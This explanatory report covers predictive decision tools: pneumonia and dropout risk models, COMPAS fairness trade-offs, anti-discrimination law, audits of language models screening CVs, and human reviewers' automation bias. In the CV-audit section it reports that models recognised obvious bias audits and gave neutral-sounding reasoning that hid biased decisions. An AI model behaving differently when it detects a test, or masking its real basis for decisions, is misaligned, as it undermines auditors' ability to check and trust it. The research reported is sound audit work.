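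Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer readable model on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a method that combines many decision trees. Asthma again seemed protective, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also get care sooner. An expert can delete the asthma term or change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but it is hard to tell from the records how large the increase should be, because so few asthmatic patients went without intensive care.

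Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the original model is correct for a health insurer but needs this repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, whereas a hospital is deciding whether to give that care.

### The people at highest risk and the people an action helps

Even a model without this fault may select the wrong people. Suppose a college can tutor 100 students and has a tool that accurately predicts dropout for two groups of 100.

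| Dropouts per 100 students | Without tutoring | With tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| Students with a score of 80% | 80 | 76 |
| Students with a score of 40% | 40 | 20 |

Most students in the first group leave because they run out of money, so tutoring keeps only four of them at college. Many in the second group are failing mathematics, and tutoring keeps 20. A college that tutors the students with the highest scores gets a fifth of the benefit it could have had. What it needs to rank students by is

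$$\text{benefit}(x)=P(\text{dropout}\mid x,\ \text{no tutoring})-P(\text{dropout}\mid x,\ \text{tutoring}),$$

and the tool estimates only the first term. A grant might help the first group much more, but the score doesn't reveal that either. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) compares the problem to diagnosis, because choosing a useful action usually requires knowing why the bad outcome is likely.

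Many organisations assume that the people in greatest need will benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems make this assumption when they select patients for extra care, so correcting the target from cost to illness does not remove it. The assumption may often be roughly right, since a patient with no serious illness has little to gain from a dedicated nurse, but a patient who is close to death may also gain little.

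Estimating benefit usually takes an experiment, because nobody can observe the same student both with tutoring and without it. Some researchers have built tools that recommend actions based on their estimated effects. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot of one such tool, which suggested the employment programme it estimated would be best for each jobseeker. Researchers gave the tool to randomly chosen caseworkers, who largely ignored its suggestions.

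### Decisions that change the next training data

Decisions based on a tool also change the records that developers use to retrain it. Suppose the college now tutors everyone with a predicted risk above 30%. Students in the second group have a 40% risk, so they all get tutoring, and only 20% drop out. The college retrains the tool on these records. Like the old version, the new one summarises its training data accurately, so it gives similar students a risk of 20%. The college then stops tutoring them, and 40% drop out again.

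Feedback can also make a prediction seem more accurate than it was. A lender that charges higher interest to people with poor scores makes their loans harder to repay. Some borrowers default for that reason, and the new records then appear to justify the higher rate. Dobbe describes the same effect in policing, where more patrols lead to more recorded arrests.

The college can avoid much of the problem by recording who received tutoring and separately estimating the risk without it. This works only if some similar students went without tutoring, which is one reason to allocate a few places at random. Researchers who evaluate a tool face the same difficulty. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of the care programme on patients' health, because such an effect would have made it hard to use health to judge the tool's scores.

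### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012, Wisconsin's education department launched software that estimated whether pupils in grades 5 to 8, aged roughly 10 to 14, would finish high school on time. It used more than 40 facts, including test scores, family income and school size, and labelled each pupil low, moderate or high risk. School counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The department recommended starting with the high-risk pupils but did not require it.

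*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97% of the low-risk pupils did, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of the high-risk ones. The AUC was 0.80, which is good for a forecast made four years ahead. The software consistently underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, but that matters less if schools use only the ranking. The ranking was also flawed, because among pupils with an actual 80% chance of graduating, White pupils' scores were around 35% and other pupils' around 60%. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore have reached the White pupils before others with the same chance of graduating.

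The researchers tested whether a high-risk label helped pupils by comparing those just below and just above the system's cut-off, a method called a regression discontinuity design. The software labelled a pupil high-risk if the upper end of its estimate of their chance of graduating was below 78.5%. Pupils at 78.4% and 78.6% are practically alike, but only those at 78.4% got the label. If the graduation rate jumps at the cut-off, the label is the likely reason.

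Among the 1,888 pupils closest to the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the researchers couldn't rule out that the label had no effect. The moderate label raised the rate by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low label (interval −2.7 to 7.1). The researchers had excluded pupils in districts that never opened the software, so those pupils don't explain this result.

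However, the study doesn't rule out a large benefit from the labels. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade and labels about 11% of them high risk. If the effect were the same for all of those pupils, the central estimate would mean about 340 more graduates a year, with an interval from about 140 fewer to 830 more.

The comparison also can't show what the whole system achieved. If counsellors with a fixed number of hours moved their attention from moderate-risk pupils to high-risk ones, the high-risk pupils would gain partly at the expense of the others. Trials that compare schools with and without such software avoid this problem. Perdomo and colleagues describe one that randomly assigned about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states to use an early-warning system. After a year, slightly fewer pupils were chronically absent in the schools using the system, but the trial found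 no effect on suspensions or on the share of pupils with low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

### Targeting schools instead of pupils

One explanation is that schools had too little guidance or money to act on the warnings. Perdomo and colleagues think this is plausibly part of the reason, but they doubt that Wisconsin needed individual scores to find struggling pupils. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts.

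The researchers trained one model on all the facts and another only on facts about schools and districts, then looked at the 11% of pupils each rated most at risk. On-time graduation was 61% in the group chosen using all the facts and 68% in the group chosen using only school and district facts. They argue that if help raised each pupil's chance of graduating by five points, it would produce the same number of extra graduates in either group. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that the school-based approach is "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Officials can use it to direct money towards smaller classes or better buildings, which they would not identify from an individual pupil's score.

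The argument assumes that help works equally well for all pupils except those who are almost certain to graduate anyway. As in the tutoring example, help might instead work best for pupils with the weakest records, which would make the individual scores more useful than the researchers conclude, or for pupils who are nearly passing, which would make them less useful. Targeting schools also misses struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of pupils had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model but were outside the school-based group. Perdomo and colleagues caution against applying their findings to places with a very different population, such as New York City.

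### Better predictions or more places

Perdomo found in theoretical work that an agency with very few places usually does more good by adding places than by predicting better. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) examine this choice in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, using records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained a model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011, then used it to predict how long people who became unemployed in 2015 would be out of work. The model's $R^2$ was 0.15. About 15% of periods of unemployment lasted more than a year, Germany's definition of long-term unemployment.

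| Share of jobseekers the agency can screen | Share of the long-term unemployed it finds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28% |
| 25% | 56% |
| About 40% | 75% |

Picking people at random would find 10%, 25% and 40%, so even this weak model is a big improvement on chance. But the agency also gains a lot by screening more people with the same model. To compare the two options, the researchers use the prediction-access ratio:

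$$\text{PAR}=\frac{\text{extra share found by screening more people}}{\text{extra share found by predicting better}}$$

A ratio of 2 means that a given increase in screening finds twice as many additional people as a given increase in $R^2$. The agency should then expand screening unless the expansion costs more than twice as much as improving the model. With steps of 10 percentage points in screening and 0.1 in $R^2$, the ratio for the German model was above 1 at small screening capacities and at some larger ones. In the mathematical version, better prediction matters most when a model explains almost none of the variation or almost all of it, and most real systems fall in between.

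A simpler model may also be good enough. A decision tree at most four questions deep, which fits on a sheet of paper, had an $R^2$ about 5% lower than the complex model and found 1% to 8% fewer of the people it was meant to find. The agency could make up the difference by screening a few more jobseekers, and caseworkers could understand why the tool had picked someone.

An agency using the ratio still has to answer the hardest question about costs itself. It can usually hire another caseworker, but it may be unable to raise $R^2$ from 0.15 to 0.25 at any price, given that the best teams in the Fragile Families Challenge improved only slightly on simple models. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also count the people an agency finds, not those it helps back into work. They treat a false alarm as harmless, which is reasonable for an offer of job counselling but not for a fraud investigation.

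### The cost of waiting

Agencies can often make predictions more accurate by waiting for more information. A school knows much more about a pupil after two years than after two weeks. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) shows mathematically that waiting can still make the allocation of help worse, because the people who most need it are the first to leave.

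Suppose 20 of 100 pupils each have a 50% chance of dropping out every year, and the other 80 have a 10% chance. An early, unreliable tool might find 12 of the 20. After a year, about ten of the 20 will have dropped out, so even a perfect tool could find only the ten who remain. The pupils still in school will also be more alike, which makes them harder to rank. In the researchers' model, predictions for individuals keep improving, but the ranking of those who remain can get worse, most easily when people's risks differ widely.

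How early to act is less clear. The researchers derive a time after which waiting longer can't improve the result, assuming that help is completely effective and is given all at once. This limit is half the total period plus a term that grows as places become scarcer. With places for 10% of people and the widest inequality the formula covers, the extra term is more than eight time steps. The limit therefore falls within the period only if the period has more than about 16 steps, and a high school that reviews its pupils once a year has only four. Nobody has tested the idea in schools, so for short periods the case for acting early depends on the researchers' simulations, some of which used dropout rates from a US survey that began in 1988. In these simulations, the best time to help was also earlier when inequality was greater or more places were available.

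### Evaluating a tool as an intervention

Liu and colleagues propose treating the introduction of a tool as a policy change. Their working paper grew out of a workshop whose participants included critics of prediction, such as Narayanan, and people who build statistical methods for it. They want evaluators to trace a tool's effects from the prediction to the staff's decision and then to what happens to people. A tool can fail at any of these points. It may predict badly, staff may ignore it, or the help they provide may not work.

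An evaluator would first set out the organisation's resources, how its staff use them and which outcomes it hopes to improve. The evaluator would then decide what to compare the tool with. Without software, the agency would probably use staff judgement or priority categories, such as families with young children, so the tool has to improve on those rather than on random selection. The evaluator would also count the full cost of buying, running and maintaining the tool, since the agency could spend that money on more places.

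Liu and colleagues collect mixed results, some of them encouraging. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used students' data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. The trial shows that data-driven help can work, but it tested the programme as a whole. Good advisers might have achieved much of the gain with a simple list of students who were failing a course.

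### Repairing targets, and testing the result

Defenders of these tools can reply that the best-known failures were easy to repair. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that biases caused by the target are fixable, and the 84% reduction required no new statistical method. An expert could quickly delete the asthma term from the pneumonia model.

This reply is strong when the problem is a bad proxy and someone has better data. Obermeyer and colleagues had the tool's scores, insurance claims and medical records for the same patients. Most outsiders have none of these. People noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what every doctor knows, and a similar error about a less familiar condition could stay in a model for years. Repair also helps less when a score predicts risk but the decision depends on benefit. A developer can use existing records to make a tool predict illness instead of cost,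 but those records may contain no reliable information about how much the extra care would help each patient.

A randomised trial could supply that information. Wisconsin, for example, could divide schools or pupils at random into three groups with the same amount of help available. The software would choose who gets help in the first group, counsellors would choose as they normally do in the second, and a lottery among pupils with some sign of difficulty would decide in the third. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the software chooses better than the counsellors. The lottery group would include pupils with and without help at many levels of risk, so it would show who benefits most. Researchers have already run trials that randomise whether judges see a risk score.

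The trial would have to be large, but not impossibly so. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in graduation from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

pupils. For a rise from 70% to 75%, that is about 1,250 in each group, and Wisconsin labels roughly 7,000 pupils in each grade high risk every year. A rise of only two points would take about 8,100 in each group, and assigning whole schools instead of pupils would increase both numbers.

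The state would also have to wait at least four years for the new ninth-graders to graduate. It could get an answer sooner by measuring attendance, but attendance is another proxy. In the 73-school trial, absences fell slightly and grades did not improve.

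## Can errors be spread fairly between groups?

A tool can improve decisions on average even if most of its mistakes harm one group. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, the risk score that some courts consult before deciding whether to release a defendant.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2014 Brisha Borden, 18, and a friend picked up a bicycle and a scooter in a Florida suburb and tried to ride them, but dropped them when a woman shouted that they belonged to her child. Police charged the pair with burglary and petty theft of goods worth $80. The previous summer, Vernon Prater, 41, had shoplifted tools worth $86.35. He had already served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, while Borden had a record of juvenile misdemeanours. COMPAS gave Borden, who is Black, a risk score of 8 out of 10 and Prater, who is white, a 3. Two years later Borden had no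 new charges and Prater was serving eight years for a warehouse burglary (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, *Machine Bias*, 2016).

Any imperfect tool will get some pairs of people the wrong way round, so the journalists also looked for a pattern. They obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts behind this table, which treats any score above 4 as a flag:

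| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number followed for two years | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (arrested again) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged as high risk. White defendants who were arrested again were much more likely than Black ones to have received a low risk score.

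Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS and is now called Equivant, analysed the same data and rejected the charge of bias. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company objected that the journalists' measures ignored the two groups' different base rates. It preferred to compare precision, which was about the same for both groups, so a flag meant roughly the same risk whatever the defendant's race. The score also ranked defendants about equally well within each group, correctly ordering 62.5% of pairs of white defendants and 62.3% of pairs of Black defendants by ProPublica's calculation.

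ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with the same number of earlier offences. But this comparison controlled for whether defendants were arrested again as well, and a score that means the same risk for both groups can fail such a test for the same reason its false positive rates can differ.

### Why both sides could be right

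Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$. The tool correctly flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct flag there are $(1-\text{precision})/\text{precision}$ wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the $(1-p)N$ people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

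Suppose a tool has a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 40%, so the tool finds 240 of the 400 people with the outcome and wrongly flags 160 of the other 600, or 26.7%. In the second group the base rate is 20%, so the tool finds 120 of the 200 people with the outcome and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800, or 10%. A person without the outcome is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group as in the second, even though nobody designed the tool to treat the first group more harshly.

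The same formula splits the gap in Broward County into three factors. The difference in base rates alone would make Black defendants' false positive rate 1.63 times white defendants'. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were arrested again than of the white defendants who were, which multiplies the ratio by 1.38. Its slightly higher precision for Black defendants multiplies the ratio by 0.85. Together, these factors give the ratio of 1.91 that ProPublica found.

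*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this formula to show that if two groups have different base rates and the tool has the same precision for both, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The exception is a tool whose flags are never wrong, because its false positive rate is zero for both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without needing a threshold. They set three conditions:

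- Among people in either group who get a score of, say, 30%, 30% have the outcome (calibration).
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

No method can meet all three unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. The proof is short. Let $x$ be the average score of people without the outcome and $y$ the average score of people with it. If the score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

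$$p=(1-p)\,x+p\,y,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x=\frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

The last two conditions require $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups. If $p$ differs between the groups, this is possible only when $y=1$ and $x=0$, so the tool must give everyone with the outcome a score of 100% and everyone else a score of zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

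The theorem applies to scores from any source. A judge who estimates risks by instinct faces the same conflict, so removing the software doesn't resolve it.

### Choosing which errors to equalise

An organisation therefore has to decide which measure matters most for the decision at hand. In the example with base rates of 40% and 20%, it might consider these combinations, all of which satisfy the formula:

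| What is equal | Precision | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and false negatives | 60% and 60% | 40% and 40% | 26.7% and 10% |
| Precision and false positives | 60% and 60% | 77.5% and 40% | 10% and 10% |
| Both error rates | 80% and 60% | 40% and 40% | 10% and 10% |

In the second row, the tool wrongly flags 100 fewer people in the first group but misses 150 more people who do have the outcome. The third row looks best, but it requires a tool that separates people in the first group much more sharply, which the developer may be unable to build. A flag would also mean an 80% risk in one group and a 60% risk in the other. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat flagged defendants differently by race, which is why many statisticians insist on calibration.

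When a flag leads to jail, the false positive rate is important because it measures how often people who would have done nothing wrong are flagged. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives flagged defendants a longer penalty than the rest. The average difference in penalty between harmless members of the two groups is then the difference between the long and short penalties, multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If flagged defendants in Broward County waited 60 days in jail and the others 10, harmless Black defendants would wait an average of 50 × 0.214, or almost 11, days longer than harmless white defendants. When a flag brings help, it is better to equalise the false negative rate.

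Closing the gap also has drawbacks. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) estimates from the Broward County data that the trade-off between protecting the public and satisfying a fairness rule can be large. A court that wants equal false positive rates from the same scores generally has to use a different threshold for each race. It then either releases some defendants who are higher risk than people it jails, or jails extra people from the other group. In hiring, US law has prohibited different cut-off scores by race since 1991, so an employer can't use this method even if it considers the result fairer.

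### Arrests as a measure of crime

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute judged the tool by arrests. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and 400 people in each commit another crime. Police arrest 300 of those 400 in the first group but only 200 in the second, because they patrol the second group's neighbourhoods less. The recorded base rates are then 30% and 20%. A tool perfectly calibrated to arrests will rate the first group as riskier, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

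ProPublica's error rates also have this weakness. In the example, 100 of the 700 people in the first group who weren't arrested had reoffended, compared with 200 of the 800 in the second. Some people counted as false positives would therefore have been predicted correctly, and more of them would be in the group that police watch less.

If true base rates were equal, the theorems would no longer rule out equal error rates, but a court would have to measure those errors against crimes that nobody recorded. It is also unclear how much of the gap in Broward County comes from policing. ProPublica found that Black defendants were also about twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated as risks for violent crime, and police probably have less discretion over arrests for robbery than for minor drug offences.

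Narayanan concludes that fairness measures are at best diagnostics. A large gap is a reason to investigate the whole system of decisions, but nobody should require a tool to meet a particular number. If ProPublica had found no racial gap, the court would still have been jailing people based on a score they could hardly challenge.

That is sensible advice when the recorded outcomes are doubtful. The court still has to choose, though, because any threshold it adopts will produce some pattern of errors. Publishing the error rates for each group at least lets people argue about that pattern.

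### Leaving race or sex out

COMPAS has no question about a defendant's race. The rule in Kleinberg and colleagues' model also uses only the facts about a person, not the person's group, and the conflict still arises. Other facts on file can stand in for group membership, as a man's home community did for race in the Pontiac parole table. Similarly, a gap in employment often indicates that someone is a mother.

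Leaving out a characteristic such as sex can make a tool unfair. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high-risk were arrested again within two years, compared with 61.2% of high-risk men, so the same label overstated women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

Removing a protected characteristic from the data may not protect an organisation in court. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) explain in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* that using an exact proxy for the characteristic counts as direct discrimination under UK law. Courts have treated pregnancy as an exact proxy for being female, and did the same with a state retirement age that differed for men and women. Direct discrimination doesn't require intent. Sargeant and Magnusson say that computer scientists often advise deleting protected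 characteristics because they have American law in mind, whereas British law has no general ban on knowing or considering them.

The law can also forbid treating people differently because of a characteristic even when it predicts the outcome. European insurers used to charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data, until a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice ended the practice in 2012.

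### Disparate impact and the search for a fairer model

American law separates disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination or the explicit use of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. Disparate impact is usually easier to show for software. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes how a case proceeds. A rejected borrower first shows that the lender approves, say, men more often than women. The lender can answer that its model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The borrower can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the lender equally well with a smaller gap in approval rates.

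In 1978, federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule for the first step in employment cases. They generally treated it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of another's. Because this rule of thumb uses a ratio, the same gap in percentage points can pass or fail. An employer that selects 50% of white applicants and 47% of Black applicants passes with a ratio of 0.94, but one that selects 10% and 7% fails with a ratio of 0.7.

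The last step has become more important because equally accurate models can treat groups quite differently. Two lending models might each wrongly refuse 100 good applicants out of 1,000, but those 100 might include 60 women under the first model and only 45 under the second. Even retraining a model from a different random starting point can change who gets refused. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a developer who makes some effort can almost certainly find a model that is no less accurate than its first one and has a smaller gap between groups.

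Companies reply that such a search might never end. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a stopping rule. Let $c$ be the cost of training another model and $b$ the value of reducing the gap by one percentage point. The company may stop when

$$b\times(\text{expected further reduction in the gap})\le c$$

If another model costs €100 and the company values a one-point reduction at €5,000, it can stop when it expects the next model to reduce the gap by less than 0.02 points. The company can't know that expected reduction, so the researchers derive an upper limit on it from the models trained so far. On public credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten.

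Given these numbers, a large lender can't easily claim that a basic search is too expensive. But someone still has to choose $b$, and a company that puts a low value on fairness can stop searching early. Retraining also leaves the data and the target unchanged, even though choosing a different target nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected in the health-spending experiment. The search usually aims to narrow the gap in selection rates, so it can't remove the conflict between precision and error rates.

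Laufer and colleagues also warn that courts could be misled, because once a dispute begins, someone can always construct a rule that looks perfect on the existing records. For example, a rule could approve exactly the past borrowers who repaid and then approve all recent applicants. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap between groups on the new data, but it would be useless to a lender. Courts therefore have to judge whether an alternative would work on future applicants, and a simple model generally deserves more trust than a complicated one built for the lawsuit.

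### US federal enforcement since 2025

Federal agencies used to encourage companies to search for less discriminatory models, though they disagreed about how much a company should spend. Hays and colleagues recount that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau asked lenders to look for such models. The housing department said in 2020 that companies need not accept "materially greater costs", then said in 2023 that some extra cost would not rule out an alternative.

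In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact liability a low priority. In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints of job discrimination, told its staff to close charges based only on disparate impact.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. Applicants can still sue, and in June 2026 a federal judge allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, a maker of hiring software. But private claimants now have to do more of the work of building a case themselves. A rejected applicant knows only their own result, while the employer and the vendor hold the records needed to show a gap between groups. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, note that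 few laws require anyone to audit hiring tools. New York City has one of the few that do.

### Audits of language models that read CVs

Outsiders can test a language model without the employer's records by sending it two CVs that differ only in the candidate's name. Researchers have long tested human employers this way. In one American experiment with about 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

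Bias in language models seems to have changed direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on yes-or-no decisions about 24,024 pairs of otherwise identical candidates, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose white candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap for either race or sex.

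Gao and colleagues suggest that training meant to make models behave well overcorrected at first and later improved. That is plausible, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only 2023 model they tested, and other experiments don't fit a simple reversal. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a test with about 361,000 fictitious CVs in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Wilson and Caliskan (*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, 2024) found that models that search for CVs matching a job description disadvantaged Black men in up to 100% of cases. An audit that reports race and sex separately could miss this kind of bias.

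Most of the evidence is American, but *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a preference for women in a Japanese setting too. Across 2,976 pairs of otherwise identical candidates, those with female names scored 0.162 points higher on average than those with male names. The difference was statistically significant for four of the five models.

Seemingly irrelevant details can bring out bias in a model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models that showed little bias when instructed not to discriminate. They kept those instructions but added a real company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. If a model interviewed 50% of one group and 38%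 of the other, the ratio would be 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule.

Removing names didn't solve the problem. When Karvonen and Marks listed membership of a college's alumni network on anonymous CVs, the models' decisions still depended on whether the college was historically Black. The models gave neutral-sounding justifications in their written reasoning, so a recruiter reading it would not have noticed the bias. Editing the models internally worked better. The researchers found the patterns of activity that differed between Black and white candidates, and between men and women, and set them to the midpoint for every candidate. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. However, an employer that rents a commercial model generally can't edit it this way.

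A model's bias can also depend on the question it is given. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions for six ethnic groups. Every model gave men higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The average difference for GPT-4o mini was $899. Part of the gap came from wording, because the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions used ones such as "empathetic". With identical wording, male names and pronouns still raised the estimates in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. An employer's software could therefore favour women when selecting people to interview but favour men when setting pay.

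In the most careful test of recent models, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and medical emergencies to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned tests showed a significant difference by race or sex after correction for the number of comparisons. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic difference in the rankings. An employer can correct for this order effect by running each comparison several times with the candidates in different orders.

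Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models recognise obvious audits. When four applications differed only in the names, the models always ranked them equal. When asked openly what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. The researchers got usable rankings by disguising the test among applications of varying quality. They had only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision, and for loans and emergencies they couldn't rule out ranking gaps as large as those in earlier work.

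Simple tests of recent models now seem unlikely to show large, consistent bias against Black or female applicants. Karvonen and Marks' results are still a good reason for an employer to test the exact model, instructions and job advertisements it uses, and to retest when the vendor updates the model.

### One tool, many employers

Audits of a single employer can't detect a problem that arises when many employers use the same tool. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular qualified applicant is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same tool in the same way, they all reject the same 20% of qualified applicants. In both cases, each employer's error rate is 20%, and qualified applicants receive an average of two rejections.

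Real hiring falls somewhere between these two cases. Employers set different thresholds and advertise different jobs, and human recruiters' mistakes aren't independent either, since recruiters often share prejudices. If five of the employers used one tool and the other five used a second tool whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's, 4% of qualified applicants would be rejected by every employer.

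The concern is serious because a few suppliers serve so many firms. Gao and colleagues cite a report that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software, though they may not all use the same model or settings. Laufer and colleagues' point about equally accurate models makes the outcome harder to justify to applicants whom every employer rejects, because another model that was just as good on average might have accepted some of them.

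Equal error rates between groups would not stop a tool from rejecting the same applicants at every employer that uses it, because it could shut out the same share of men and women. The vendor is in the best position to measure this problem, since it can count the applicants whom all its customers reject and compare that with the number expected if each customer decided independently. Employers could reduce the risk by using different tools, or by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants whom the software ranked low.

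## Do human reviewers catch the tool's mistakes?

If every employer's software wrongly ranks an applicant low, the applicant still has a chance if a recruiter notices the mistake. Courts, hospitals and banks likewise rely on judges, doctors and loan officers to catch their tools' mistakes. But to improve on a tool, a reviewer has to reject its wrong answers and also keep its right ones.

### How good a reviewer has to be

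Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no answers in 1,000 cases and gets 800 right. Three reviewers check its work:

| Reviewer | Right answers overridden | Wrong answers overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 800 | 0 of 200 | 800 |
| Overrides one case in five at random | 160 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 680 |
| Overrides selectively | 50 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 850 |

The second reviewer corrects 40 mistakes and creates 160 new ones. In general, if the tool is right in a share $a$ of cases, and the reviewer overrides a share $r$ of its right answers and $w$ of its wrong ones, the share of correct decisions is

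$$a(1-r)+(1-a)w$$

This is higher than $a$ only if

$$\frac{w}{r}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

If a tool is right 80% of the time, a reviewer must be more than four times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one to correct more errors than they introduce. If the tool is right 95% of the time, they must be more than 19 times as likely. Review gets harder as tools improve because an answer the reviewer doubts is more likely to be right.

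The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they often aren't. A judge who thinks needless jail is worse than a missed hearing may release some people who are more likely than not to miss court. Those overrides will look like errors to someone who only counts correct predictions.

### Accepting too much and rejecting the wrong things

Reviewers can accept a tool's answers uncritically, which is called automation bias, or override too many correct ones. The same person can do both, as Ben Green and Yiling Chen found in an early laboratory study, *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They asked online workers to predict defendants' behaviour, with or without a risk score. Participants who saw the score predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they couldn't judge their own accuracy or the score's. Seeing the score also led them to raise their estimates for Black defendants and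 lower them for white ones. However, the participants weren't judges, and their answers didn't affect anyone's liberty.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who saw only correct advice. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Neither group worked without advice, so the gap includes both the harm of bad advice and the loss of good advice.

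Doctors can also ignore good advice. In a trial of 50 American doctors, published by Goh and colleagues in 2024, those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% and those who used only conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who couldn't consult it.

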